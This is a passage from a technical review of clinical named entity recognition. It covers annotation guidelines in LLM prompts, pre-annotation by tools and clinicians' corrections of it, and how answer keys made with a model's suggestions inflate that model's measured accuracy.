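| Collection | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek |
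|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | 0.46 → 0.73 | 0.40 → 0.63 | 0.31 → 0.55 |
| BC5CDR | 0.80 → 0.85 | 0.68 → 0.76 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| BioRED | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.61 → 0.67 | 0.45 → 0.53 |

All three collections consist of abstracts, but their schemas differ. BC5CDR has two familiar types, chemicals and diseases. NCBI Disease divides diseases into four types: specific diseases, classes of disease, disease names that modify another noun, and combined mentions such as "breast and ovarian cancer". A model given only the names of these four types is unlikely to apply them as the annotators did. With the guidelines in the prompt, GPT-5's precision on NCBI Disease rose from 0.45 to 0.78.

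Models also need to be able to apply the guidelines. When Kim and colleagues gave them to each model family, the setting with more reasoning always scored higher than the one with little or none. GPT-5 gained 0.04 to 0.07, and DeepSeek rose from 0.29 to 0.55 on NCBI Disease. Reasoning helped less without guidelines, which fits GPT-5's small gain on the Brazilian notes.

Guidelines in the prompt may not help small models. In Kim and colleagues' pilot tests, smaller models that run on local hardware did not reliably follow the refined guidelines, which is a drawback for hospitals that have to keep their notes in-house.

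### Letting a model write the rules

Writing good guidelines takes time and expertise, and a project can rarely reuse another's definitions unchanged. In *Synthesized Annotation Guidelines are Knowledge-Lite Boosters for Clinical Information Extraction*, Hsu, Ugbala and colleagues (2025) therefore had a language model write the guidelines with almost no human input. The method relies on the model's ability to summarise knowledge and turn it into instructions, which then go into the extraction prompt.

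They tested the result without worked examples on four tasks, using exact matching:

| Task | Gain in F1 over a prompt without guidelines |
|---|---|
| Events, 2012 i2b2 | 25.86% |
| Time expressions, 2012 i2b2 | 4.36% |
| 2014 i2b2 | 0.20% |
| 2018 n2c2 | 7.75% |

In most tasks, the model-written guidelines did as well as human-written ones or better, by 1.15% to 4.14%.

The abstract does not specify whether these percentages are relative gains or percentage points. The largest gain, 25.86%, would raise an F1 of 0.40 to 0.50 if it is relative, but to 0.66 if it is in percentage points. The gain on the 2014 collection is negligible either way.

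The variation probably has much to do with how easy it is to guess what each type covers. In the 2012 collection, "event" covers problems, tests and treatments, but also hospital departments, occurrences such as an admission, and words such as "reported" that show where information came from. Few people would guess all this from the word "event". The 2014 task is to find details that could identify a patient, such as names, dates and phone numbers, and a model needs little explanation of those. Differences in the starting scores could also contribute, since a model that already does well has less room to improve.

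Kim and colleagues used a related method, but they started from human guidelines and had a model refine them. They describe the steps in detail:

1. The model annotates ten abstracts using the current guidelines.
2. A program compares the result with the answer key, groups the errors by the type the model gave and the type it should have given, and selects the largest group.
3. The model compares these errors with entities it got right and explains what distinguishes them.
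4. The model turns the explanation into a general rule that includes at least one exception.
5. The model adds the rule to the guidelines and annotates the ten abstracts again. If the score has not improved, the process stops and the last change is dropped.

In one run, GPT-5 at first missed seven mentions of disease classes. It tended to overlook conditions that appeared in a list, such as "microcephaly, mental retardation, and short stature". With a new rule to mark each condition in such a list, it missed only one. But the rule also produced a false positive in a sentence about a disorder "characterized by copper accumulation in the liver".

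On the 100 test abstracts, the refined guidelines typically raised F1 by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gains were statistically significant on all three collections for Gemini but on none for DeepSeek. Refinement with GPT-5 on BioRED cost about $4 and took about 28 minutes, so even a small gain may be worth having. However, Kim and colleagues note that ten abstracts may not contain some errors that are common in the rest of the collection.

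### A long prompt that did worse

Results in Baroian's *Supervised Fine-Tuning or In-Context Learning?* (2025) seem to count against putting guidelines in the prompt. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.831 with a short prompt on posts from CADEC, a collection of 1,250 patient reviews of the painkiller diclofenac and the cholesterol drug Lipitor. With a longer prompt that contained many more instructions and five complete posts as examples, its F1 was 0.787. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 100 examples with the long prompt raised the score to 0.871.

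The long prompt raised recall from 0.826 to 0.854 but lowered precision from 0.835 to 0.729. It also took about twice as long to run.

This was not a good test of annotation guidelines, because the long prompt contradicts the guidelines that CADEC's annotators followed. In CADEC, a disease or symptom is the patient's reason for taking the drug, and a "finding" can be a problem that the patient did not experience. The long prompt defines a disease as any diagnosed condition and a finding as an observation or test result. Other instructions, such as "Maintain consistency in multi-token entities", are too general to help choose a label. The prompt also requires one label per word, but one of its examples gives three labels for the five words "severe headache after taking aspirin".

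These faults can't explain the whole difference. Diseases, symptoms and findings make up only 11% of the entities in CADEC, so wrong definitions of them affect few cases. The short prompt has faults too, including an example that labels a headache from Lipitor as a symptom instead of an adverse reaction. But it also includes an instruction to leave a word unmarked when uncertain, which may be why its precision was higher. The two prompts differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in results to length alone.

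Baroian also questions whether the results are valid. The fine-tuned encoders scored between 0.60 and 0.64, in some cases well below what other researchers obtained with the same models on CADEC. A difference of 0.04 between two prompts in this experiment is weak evidence that detailed instructions do harm.

### Descriptions before and after fine-tuning

A more controlled comparison comes from the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia. Calcina, Novak and Mladenić (2025), in *Semantic Prompting for Large Language Models in Biomedical Named Entity Recognition*, changed only the descriptions of the entity types. They used 200 published case reports, seven types, and five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. These are the exact F1 scores:

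| Model | A few examples | Examples and detailed descriptions | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with detailed descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.251 | 0.301 | 0.705 | 0.700 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.270 | 0.221 | 0.708 | 0.710 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.230 | 0.244 | 0.688 | 0.687 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 0.142 | 0.227 | 0.701 | 0.688 |
| TxGemma-9B-Chat | 0.273 | 0.329 | 0.684 | 0.709 |

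Without fine-tuning, the descriptions helped four of the five models, and three of the gains were statistically significant. The fifth, Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 0.270 to 0.221, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by about the same amount. The main difference between the two is that Meta trained the Instruct model to follow instructions, so the base model may have been unable to use the extra text.

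After fine-tuning, the descriptions made little difference. TxGemma improved reliably, DeepSeek-Qwen got reliably worse, and the other three barely changed. The models may have already learned the information in the descriptions from the annotated sentences. As in the Japanese study, fine-tuning improved results far more than the descriptions did.

The content of the descriptions may have limited their effect. Calcina and colleagues wrote them by combining the collection's documentation with definitions from the Oxford English Dictionary. The short description of age was "The age of the patient." The long one first defined age as the time a patient has lived, which gave the model no new information. It then added that words such as "newborn" and "teenage" count, which settled a question an annotator might have.

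The test could not measure the effect of adding descriptions to a prompt without examples. Most of the models failed to produce valid JSON when the prompt had neither descriptions nor examples, so they had no baseline score. With descriptions alone, four of the five models produced usable output, with exact F1 scores between 0.159 and 0.231.

Guidelines can still be useful during fine-tuning. Srivastava, Pati and Yao (2025), in *Instruction-Tuning LLMs for Event Extraction with Annotation Guidelines*, found that they helped when there was a decent amount of training data, particularly with rare event types and when a model had to work with a different schema. This is compatible with the Slovenian result, because Calcina and colleagues tested the five most frequent types in their collection, plus age and sex, and a model sees plenty of examples of frequent types in training. For a rare type,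 the model may have to rely mostly on the written definition.

### Why the gains differ so much

The clearest evidence on entity types comes from Shlyk, Montanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Steps in Biomedical Named Entity Recognition*. They tested the same four models on three collections of research texts, with and without guidelines in an otherwise identical prompt. The average gain in exact F1 was 1.8 percentage points, but it depended heavily on the collection:

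| Collection | Entity types | Change in exact F1 across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| NLM-Chem | Chemicals and drugs | +2.2 to +5.5 points |
| BC5CDR | Chemicals, diseases and symptoms | +0.1 to +2.0 points |
| NLM-Gene | Genes and proteins | −0.6 to +1.5 points |

The chemical guidelines gave specific rules, such as extracting a chemical's name and the abbreviation after it as separate entities. A rule like this applies many times in a scientific article and changes the answer each time. For genes, the models already scored between 73 and 81 without guidelines, and the rules seem to have added little to what the models were already doing.

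Examples can convey some of the same conventions as guidelines, but only for the cases they contain. An example must include an abbreviation to show a model how to mark one, but a written rule covers them all. Shlyk and colleagues found that guidelines with one example did better than five examples without guidelines.

The choice of examples therefore matters too. In *Improving few-shot named entity recognition for large language models*, Ge, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a program to find the annotated texts most similar to the input text and put them in the prompt. With five examples per prompt, LLaMA 3-70B's F1 on notes from MIMIC-III rose from 0.688 with a pool of 50 annotated texts to 0.715 with a pool of 200. A larger pool is more likely to contain a text that raises the same question as the input text. A project with a few hundred annotated sentences could choose examples this way,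 and might then gain less from written rules.

Prompt length does not seem to be a serious problem for capable models. Kim and colleagues put entire guideline documents in their prompts and obtained some of the largest gains of any study. However, long prompts cost more and take longer to process, and Calcina and colleagues warn that too much detail may overwhelm smaller models.

Guidelines in a prompt may occasionally be enough to match fine-tuning, but the evidence is weak. In tests by Shlyk and colleagues, LLaMA 3.3 with guidelines and a second step to recheck each entity's type had a higher exact F1 than three fine-tuned models on all three collections. On BC5CDR it scored 0.761, compared with 0.675 for the best fine-tuned model. But those fine-tuned models look unusually weak, because Kim and colleagues cite an earlier fine-tuned system that scored above 0.90 on BC5CDR's chemicals and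 diseases when tested on each separately.

### Better medical understanding or a closer fit to the key?

Most of the gain seems to come from a closer fit to the answer key. Ge and colleagues came close to testing the two explanations against each other, because one part of their prompt supplied general medical knowledge and other parts described the task. The medical knowledge, which came from a large US collection of medical vocabularies called the Unified Medical Language System, was largely ineffective. The models did worse with it than with the basic prompt on the MIMIC-III notes and a set of Reddit posts. The descriptions of the dataset, lists of frequent entities, notes on past errors and worked examples all helped.

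The medical background text improved scores on BC5CDR and MedMentions. But MedMentions takes its entity types from the same medical vocabularies as that text, so there the text also gave the model some information about the expected labels.

Kim and colleagues likewise attribute the low scores they found without guidelines mainly to a mismatch between a collection's conventions and the model's own reading of the text, rather than to missing knowledge.

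If the model in the knee-pain example followed the prompt at the start of this section, its exact F1 would rise from 0.50 to 1.00 on the first hospital's key and fall from 0.86 to 0.29 on the second's, even though its medical knowledge would be unchanged.

A closer fit can still make the output more useful. On MTSamples, the definitions and rules raised the share of entities that GPT-3.5 found from 53% to 68% under relaxed matching. The model must already have been able to recognise the additional entities, since a few lines of instructions were enough to make it report them. Those additional entities help a doctor or researcher who needs a complete list of problems.

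The benefit depends on whether the rules suit the purpose. Hu, Chen and colleagues noticed that the GPT models often marked abnormal results, such as "a blood sugar level of 40", as medical problems. They considered these labels clinically meaningful, but under the answer key they were errors. The correction in the invented prompt above would prevent the error and raise the score, but it would also remove a dangerously low blood sugar from the list of the patient's problems. A hospital looking for such cases would be better off without the correction, despite the lower score.

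## Do clinicians correct a tool's suggested annotations?

Clinicians correct most of the wrong annotations a tool suggests, but they leave some in place and tend to overlook entities the tool missed. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Levy and colleagues gave doctors and medical students suggestions that contained known errors. Several other studies found that suggestions save time with little or no loss of quality, but their measures could easily have missed these errors.

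### Why projects start from a tool's output

Pre-annotation is meant to save the time of annotators, who are expensive and hard to find. In *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* (Jonnagaddala, Chen and colleagues, 2021), two annotators needed about 120 hours to annotate 2,100 Australian pathology reports. They marked only details that could identify a patient, such as names and dates, about 18 per report. Marking every medical entity in a long clinical note takes far more work.

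Projects also use pre-annotation because people miss things. In *Evaluating the effects of machine pre-annotation and an interactive annotation interface* (South, Mowery and colleagues, 2014), seven annotators marked identifying details in the same 350 documents. One annotator found 66% of the details in the final answer key, and all seven together found 92%.

A tool can at least mark the easy cases consistently. In *Annotation of Trauma-related Linguistic Features in Psychiatric Electronic Health Records*, software marked explicit mentions of symptoms, traumatic events and substance abuse in 101 notes before the annotators saw them. The researchers wanted to reduce the annotators' workload and catch all the trivial cases, so that the annotators could concentrate on the complex ones.

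Some projects build their own tool for this, and others use a commercial one. Two of the best known, Amazon Comprehend Medical and Microsoft's Text Analytics for Health, are online services that take text and return a list of entities with their types. Both can also link entities to standard codes. For example, according to *New*, an announcement on the AWS blog, Amazon's service offers codes from ICD-10-CM, the US list of diagnosis codes. Both services were still on sale in 2026. Microsoft advises customers to keep a human involved in any decision about individuals that draws on the tool's output.

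### How accurate are the commercial tools?

Rough, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *How well it works*, compared the Amazon and Microsoft tools with two OpenAI models and a tool from the health-data company IQVIA. All of the researchers worked for IQVIA, so this is a vendor's own comparison. Trained nurses annotated 55 medical transcription reports, and the researchers ran each tool as sold between October 2022 and August 2023. These are the F1 scores:

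| Entity type | Amazon | Microsoft | IQVIA | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | – | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.84–0.87 | 0.82–0.83 |
| Disease or symptom | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.33–0.35 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Body structure | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.38–0.41 | 0.23–0.32 |
| Medication name | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.70–0.76 | 0.55–0.59 |
| Medication dosage | 0.47 | – | 0.86 | 0.26–0.31 | 0.28–0.33 |

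The GPT scores are ranges because the models gave different answers when the researchers repeated the same prompt five times. IQVIA's F1 of 0.83 for diseases and symptoms looks like a misprint, since the precision and recall reported beside it (0.83 and 0.75) give 0.79.

IQVIA's lead is weak evidence of how its tool would do elsewhere because, as Rough and colleagues acknowledge, the company had developed its tools on reports similar to the ones in the test. The results for the other two tools are more useful. Amazon's tool found 55% of the diseases and symptoms that the nurses had marked, and only 41% of the ones it returned matched the nurses' annotations.

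Part of that mismatch probably comes from different annotation rules. But in pre-annotation, annotators have to correct any suggestion that breaks their project's rules, even if it is medically sensible.

OpenAI has since replaced both GPT models, and the commercial tools may have changed too, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest.

### An experiment with known errors

Levy and colleagues recruited four medical school graduates and 14 third- or fourth-year medical students from nine US medical institutions. Each participant spent about eight hours marking entities in intensive-care notes and giving each entity a code from a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. The researchers compared these annotations with an existing answer key.

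In the first stage, participants chose which text to mark, and the system then recommended ten possible codes to all but five of them, who had to search for every code. Six got the normal recommendations. For the other seven, Levy and colleagues removed the correct code in a quarter of the cases where the marked text did not exactly match a term in the vocabulary.

Recommendations cut the median time to choose a code from six seconds to three, without lowering accuracy. The median participant got both the span and the code right for 80% of entities with normal recommendations and 76% without any.

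Participants were also good at noticing when the list was likely to be inadequate. They searched further more than 80% of the time when the algorithm had failed to find the correct code by itself, but only 73% of the time when Levy and colleagues had removed a code that it would normally have found. Participants got 53% of the entities with removed codes right, compared with 76% in the other two groups. For example, some accepted "ultrasonography" for "echo" instead of searching for "echocardiogram".

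In the second stage, the system also marked text in advance, suggesting a span and a code wherever the wording exactly matched a term in the vocabulary. These suggestions covered 76% of the entities in the answer key, and the participants had to find the remaining, less obvious ones themselves. All of the suggested spans were correct, but 15% of the codes were wrong.

Three people worked without these suggestions, four with the ordinary version and five with a version that flagged each code as high or low confidence. Another five saw additional suggestions with wrong spans, taken from the real errors of two older extraction programs. (These groups add up to 17, although Levy and colleagues write that all 18 people took part.)

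| Entities found | With suggestions | Without suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Entities for which the tool had suggested the right span and code | over 99% | 89% |
| Less obvious entities, with no suggestion | 58% | 74% |
| Less obvious entities made up of several words | 31% | 64% |

The tool's correct suggestions helped, because people working without it missed about one in nine of the same entities. When the tool suggested a wrong code, the median participant left it unchanged 17% of the time. Ten people accepted a code for "persistence", meaning mental perseverance, for a patient with a persistent cough. Six accepted "balloon dilatation", a procedure, for a patient whose heart showed apical ballooning, which is a medical problem. The system displayed each code's category and offered a definition at a click, but these participants evidently did not use them.

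Participants removed wrong spans slightly less often, and the five who saw them kept 33% on average. Some of these spans were obviously faulty, such as "medical conditions. Exam", which runs across two sentences and which two of the five kept. Others were ordinary words that the guidelines excluded, such as "sister". Nobody in the other groups marked any of these examples, so the participants who kept them were following the tool's suggestions.

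The more worrying result is that people with suggestions missed more of the less obvious entities, which pre-annotation is supposed to free them to look for. Everyone who worked without suggestions marked "RV thrombus", a blood clot in the heart's right ventricle, but only 46% of those with suggestions did. One plausible reason is that a partly marked note looks finished. Some of the faster participants dealt with all the suggestions first and then scanned the rest of the text.

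The comparison group had only three people, but Levy and colleagues also compared each participant's results with their own from the first stage, when nobody had pre-marked text. The share of less obvious entities found rose by an average of 4% among those who still had no suggestions and fell by an average of 12% among those who now had them. Only one person with suggestions improved.

The confidence flags made no noticeable difference. Participants said they paid little attention to them, although 90% of the high-confidence codes were correct, compared with only 70% of the low-confidence ones.

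More accurate annotators were not reliably better at rejecting wrong codes either. One person who had been more accurate than average in the first stage accepted 58% of the wrong codes, while another who had been less accurate than average accepted only 8%. A hospital could not avoid the problem just by choosing its best annotators.

The participants did not notice the change in their own work. In the exit survey, all said the suggestions made it easier to mark the remaining entities. One participant, whose share of less obvious entities had fallen from 63% to 37%, wrote, "I made sure to double check if there were parts that were not annotated."

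People with suggestions still had slightly higher recall overall. The tool's suggestions covered about three-quarters of the entities, so the gain on these outweighed the loss on the rest. For a project that needs as many entities as possible, the suggestions were a net benefit. But people with suggestions tended to miss the same kinds of entities as the tool, which is a problem if their annotations are later used to train or test a similar tool.

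The exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The rate for wrong spans comes from five people, and the paper gives the number of wrong spans as 21 in one place and 32 in another. Most participants were students, and nothing depended on their answers, so they may have been less careful than staff working on real records. The suggestions came from simple matching against a vocabulary. A modern language model would miss fewer entities, but its errors might be more plausible and harder to spot.

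### How much time do suggestions save?

Levy and colleagues found that a tool's suggestions saved only a little time. Participants took a median of five seconds to confirm a correct suggestion and seven to choose a code for the same entity without a suggestion. But when the suggested code was wrong, they took an average of five seconds longer than with no suggestion. If each correct suggestion saves two seconds and each wrong one adds five, a tool has to be right more than about 71% of the time to save time overall. This is a rough estimate, because these times do not include reading the note and finding the entity.

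South and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They used software that the US Department of Veterans Affairs had developed to find names, dates and other identifying details. It worked well on the department's own records but had an F1 of 0.27 on the MTSamples reports used in the experiment, and 67% of its 8,181 suggestions were wrong. The seven annotators took 13.6 seconds per annotation with suggestions and 13.7 without.

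The annotators' average F1 against the final key also fell, from 0.84 without suggestions to 0.81 with them, a statistically significant difference. When the researchers pooled all the annotations, precision dropped from 0.91 to 0.81, while recall dropped only from 0.82 to 0.80. The annotators deleted many of the wrong suggestions but evidently left others in place, as Levy and colleagues' participants did.

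The annotators with suggestions also had a feature that looked for repetitions of whatever they had just marked, but they used it for only 3.6% of annotations, so it probably had little effect on the results. South and colleagues note a similar earlier conclusion by Ogren and colleagues that, for clinical entities, suggestions from an outside system slowed annotators down and did little to improve quality.

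Jonnagaddala and colleagues used a more accurate tool and saved much more time. They adapted an existing program to Australian names and addresses, and 93% to 96% of its annotations agreed with those of the annotators. The project divided its 2,100 reports into three equal groups and used a different method for each:

| Method | First annotator's time | Total time | Average agreement with the final key |
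|---|---|---|---|
| One person annotates, a second reviews | 24.65 hours | 37.4 hours | 0.978 |
| Two people annotate independently | 25.9 hours | 55.2 hours | 0.966 |
| Tool annotates, one person corrects, a second reviews | 10.8 hours | 27.75 hours | 0.971 |

The fairest comparison is between the first and third methods because they differ mainly in the use of the tool. The tool reduced the first annotator's time by 56% and the total time by 26%. These figures exclude the time to adapt the program, which Jonnagaddala and colleagues assumed was minimal.

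Jonnagaddala and colleagues nevertheless describe pre-annotation as "not reliable in terms of quality" compared with the first method, which they recommend. They cite an agreement of 0.87 to 0.90 for pre-annotation and 0.96 for the first method, but the lower figures compare the tool's annotations with each annotator's, so they measure how much the annotators changed, not the quality of the corrected annotations. The last column of the table is a better guide to quality, and in it the methods differ by little more than 0.01.

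Other studies have also reported time savings. *Evaluating the impact of pre-annotation on annotation speed and potential bias* (Lingren, Deleger and colleagues, 2014) tested dictionary-based suggestions for marking diseases and symptoms in clinical trial announcements. According to South and colleagues, the suggestions saved a significant amount of time and had no effect on agreement or accuracy. In *Markup* (2021), two annotators took an average of about 37 minutes to annotate a set of clinic letters with suggestions and 48 minutes without them, and agreement did not change significantly.

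Language models can now supply the suggestions. In *LLMs Accelerate Annotation for Medical Information Extraction* (2023), Google researchers used the company's PaLM 2 model to mark medications before experts checked them. This took 11.3 minutes per document, 58% less than the 26.7 minutes for the original human process, which included less qualified staff. Compared with experts working alone, the saving was only 26%. The smaller figure is more relevant to a hospital whose experts already annotate notes by themselves.

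Annotations made with and without the model differed by only 0.003 in F1, although precision was slightly lower with the model. The researchers scored both sets against an existing i2b2 answer key, which is a stronger test than comparing annotators with one another or with a key they helped make.

### Why other studies could miss the effect

Levy and colleagues point out that earlier studies of pre-annotation generally had only two to four annotators. People react very differently to suggestions. In the responses they quote, one participant's share of less obvious entities fell by 26 percentage points and another's by one. A study with two annotators could therefore find a very large problem or none, depending on who took part.

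The number of annotators does not explain everything, since South and colleagues had seven. Quality fell in their study, but their tool was so poor that the result is weak evidence of how people treat suggestions that are usually right.

The type of entity also matters. Dates, hospital numbers and names of people are fairly easy to recognise, and annotators choose between a few types rather than 400,000 codes. Jonnagaddala and colleagues note that finding identifying details depends little on the clinical context. Drug names are also relatively distinctive. Levy and colleagues found the largest losses among entities made up of several words, such as "decompensated CHF" (worsening heart failure), where an annotator has to decide whether the adjective belongs to the entity. Annotators have fewer chances to overlook such phrases in a task that contains few of them.

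Measures of overall agreement can hide the effect even when it is large. Suppose a note has 100 entities and a tool correctly suggests 76 of them. Levy and colleagues' percentages give roughly these results for each annotator:

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Found among the 76 entities that the tool suggests | 68 | 76 |
| Found among the 24 that it misses | 18 | 14 |
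| Total found | 86 | 90 |
| Agreement between two annotators | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The agreement figures assume that the two annotators overlook entities independently and mark no incorrect ones. With suggestions, each annotator overlooks ten of the 24 entities that the tool missed, compared with six without suggestions. But total recall rises, and the annotators agree more because both accept the same 76 entities. A researcher who looked only at the last two rows would therefore conclude that pre-annotation had improved the work.

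Wrong suggestions can have a similar effect. If two annotators both leave "sister" marked as a medical entity, the mistake counts as agreement and makes pre-annotation look better. If they later settle their differences to produce the answer key, they will not discuss "sister" because they both marked it.

An existing key like the one used with PaLM 2 avoids the second problem but does not fully solve the first, because a single F1 score still combines the entities the model suggested with those it missed. To find out whether the experts had become less thorough, the researchers would have to report recall separately for these two groups of entities.

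The studies that found no loss of quality therefore don't contradict Levy and colleagues, who also found that overall recall did not fall. Suggestions from an accurate tool probably save time without making the annotations worse on average, but the errors that remain are more likely to have come from the tool.

### Keeping annotators alert

Levy and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the problem, though they did not test them. In one, the first annotator works on unmarked text, and only a second annotator sees the tool's suggestions and adds whatever the first one missed. The tool still helps catch overlooked entities, but most of the time saving is lost.

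Another safeguard is to plant wrong suggestions and alert annotators whenever they accept one. The system could also suggest spans without codes, so that nobody can accept a complete annotation with one click. Levy and colleagues also recommend suggesting fewer spans and making sure they are correct, since people are slow to remove wrong ones.

In their first stage, recommending codes after a person had chosen the text halved the time needed to choose a code, and recall did not fall. As a simpler compromise, a project that has to assign codes could keep that feature and leave the text unmarked. This would save some of the time while annotators still read the whole note themselves.

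## How does a tool-assisted answer key change the measured accuracy?

When people make an answer key by correcting a tool's output, some of the tool's errors stay in the key, and the tool then scores higher than it should. Other models can score too high or too low, depending on whether they make the same errors.

In an invented example, a note contains 100 true entities, and a tool suggests 70 of them plus 10 wrong ones. Reviewers correct the output about as well as the clinicians in Levy and colleagues' study did. They delete 7 of the 10 wrong suggestions and add 17 of the 30 entities that the tool missed. The answer key then has 90 entities, of which 87 are right and 3 are wrong.

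Measured against the truth, the tool has a precision of 70/80, a recall of 70/100 and an F1 of 0.78. Measured against this key, 73 of its 80 suggestions count as correct, and its F1 is 0.86. A perfect extractor that returns all 100 true entities scores 0.92 against this key, because the key omits 13 of those entities and includes three wrong ones that the extractor does not return. The perfect extractor's F1 is therefore 0.22 higher than the tool's when measured against the truth, but 0.06 higher when measured against this key.

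The effect is easier to see next to a key from someone who saw no suggestions. Suppose this person overlooks 13 entities at random and marks nothing wrongly, so that this key also has 87 true entities:

| Program | True F1 | F1 on the assisted key | F1 on the unassisted key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| An equally accurate program with different errors | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
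| A perfect extractor | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| A model that reproduces the assisted key exactly | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The second program finds 70% of the entities the tool found and 70% of those it missed, and none of its wrong answers is in either key. Both keys are incomplete, but the two equally accurate programs get the same score with the unassisted key and scores 0.14 apart with the assisted one. Real annotators often miss the same difficult entities as a tool does, so the difference between the keys would usually be smaller.

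Most of the tool's gain in this example comes from missing entities that the reviewers didn't add. If they had deleted all ten wrong suggestions but still added only 17 of the 30 missing entities, the tool would score 0.84. If they had added all 30 but still kept three wrong suggestions, it would score 0.80.

A project can therefore reduce the problem by making the tool suggest more. *A Domain-Specific Curated Benchmark for Entity and Document-Level Relation Extraction* (2026), which covers biomedical text, describes a pre-annotation model set to favour recall so that it would miss fewer entities. After the first round, the researchers trained this model on the corrected annotations and used it again for the second. Retraining improves the suggestions, but if the model and the reviewers both missed a kind of phrase in the first round, it also trains the model to leave out that kind of phrase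 in the second.

### An experiment with crowdworkers

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much a model's score rises when the people who make the answer key have seen the model's suggestions. They recruited 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from recorded community conversations. In the main part of the experiment, the excerpts came from discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and the 20 labels included "Getting back to normal" and "Mistrust or Skepticism". The tasks were subjective and not clinical.

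Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts without help, and a label went into the key if at least three of them chose it. Other groups of five did the same work with suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4 or Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Schroeder and colleagues then scored each model against the unassisted key and against the key from people who had seen that model's suggestions:

| Model | Mean F1, unassisted key | Mean F1, key made with its own suggestions |
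|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The models' labels were the same under both answer keys, so the whole increase came from the change of key. Without help, a majority of annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's labels. When they could see GPT-4's suggestions, the figure was 81% to 87%, depending on how the interface displayed them. The share of labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance.

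The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the data. "Basing decisions on data" applied to four excerpts in the unassisted key and 19 in the key made with GPT-4's text suggestions. A researcher using the second key would think this was a common reason for getting vaccinated.

Some of the increase may reflect better labels. The unassisted annotators showed only low to medium agreement in a preliminary test, so their key is not reliable, and GPT-4 may have helped annotators notice themes they would have missed. The experiment can't show how much of the increase came from better labels, because nobody judged which key was more accurate. Either way, a score of 0.79 would mislead readers who take it to mean that people working independently would agree with the model that often.

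The increase of 0.32 is not a good estimate for clinical notes. Whether a speaker is expressing "Trust, Rapport, & Relationships" is far more open to interpretation than whether metformin is a drug. Crowdworkers also have less reason than clinicians to trust their own judgement over a suggestion, and Schroeder and colleagues note that people with specialist knowledge might respond differently. The effect is likely to be largest in the more subjective parts of clinical entity extraction, such as deciding where a span ends or whether a vague complaint counts as a problem.

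### Pathologists with and without a model's draft

*Digital Registrar* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a study of cancer reports, found much less evidence of bias. The study used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to fill in structured forms from 893 pathology reports at a hospital in Taiwan. Two pathologists made the answer key by editing a language model's drafts, and a third settled their disagreements. The average accuracy of gpt-oss-20b across ten types of cancer was 92.0%.

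An anonymous referee objected that the initial labels came from the model under evaluation, according to the journal's published *Review Reports*. The revised article includes a control in which both pathologists also annotated 196 of the reports without a draft, and Chow and colleagues compared the kappa values with and without one.

Chow and colleagues compared kappa with and without the draft for 93 combinations of pathologist, type of cancer and form field. On average, kappa was 0.015 higher with the draft. It was higher in 14 combinations, lower in seven and unchanged in 72. The researchers conclude that the drafts did not systematically anchor the pathologists.

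Given the control, an effect as large as the one among crowdworkers is unlikely. Each pathologist has a separate kappa, so it probably measures how well that person's labels match the final key. If so, the pathologists matched the key almost as well without a draft as with one, and the drafts can't have changed many answers. If kappa instead measures agreement between the two pathologists, the evidence is weaker, because they would also agree when both accepted the same wrong suggestion.

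The model's answer for distant metastasis matched the final key in only 16.4% of cases, mainly because of different conventions for recording that a report contains no evidence of spread. The pathologists evidently did not accept whatever the model wrote, at least where it repeatedly made the same mistake.

The control leaves several possibilities open:

- **Small or local effects.** Chow and colleagues balanced the 196 reports across the types of cancer, which leaves about 20 for each. A bias that affects one report in 50 would rarely show up in a group of that size, and an average over 93 combinations could hide a bias in two or three fields.
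- **Memory.** The same two people annotated the same reports in both conditions. If they remembered a draft, their "unassisted" answers were not fully independent of it.
- **Overlooked entities.** The comparison covers fields in which the pathologists chose from a fixed set of categories. An empty field on a form is easy to notice, whereas an unmarked phrase in a long note is not. The control therefore says little about the omissions that caused most of the inflation in the invented example.

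The most useful figure would be the model's accuracy on these 196 reports, measured separately against the labels made with drafts and those made without them. The article's main text doesn't give it. The referee was concerned about the model's score, so a difference near zero would answer the objection much more directly than a comparison of kappa values.

The two pathologists co-wrote the article and knew that the drafts might bias them. A hospital's ordinary annotators may be less careful.

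### A key built from the answers a model and a person share

A model can influence an answer key even if no annotator sees its output. In *Leveraging large language models for structured information extraction from pathology reports*, Balasubramanian, Adams and colleagues (2025) tested five models on British breast cancer reports. A trained annotator and GPT-4o independently extracted 51 features from the 83 test reports. Answers they agreed on went straight into the key. A physician resolved the disagreements without knowing which answer came from GPT-4o.

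The annotator and GPT-4o agreed on 3,884 of 4,232 answers, or 91.8%. Of the 348 disagreements, the final key sided with GPT-4o in 184 and with the annotator in 154, and had a third answer in ten. These counts determine both scores:

GPT-4o: (3,884 + 184) / 4,232 = 96.1%

Annotator: (3,884 + 154) / 4,232 = 95.4%

Neither GPT-4o nor the annotator could have scored below 91.8%, whatever the physician decided. The other four models had no such minimum. If GPT-4o and the annotator made the same mistake, both got credit for it, and any model that gave the right answer was marked wrong.

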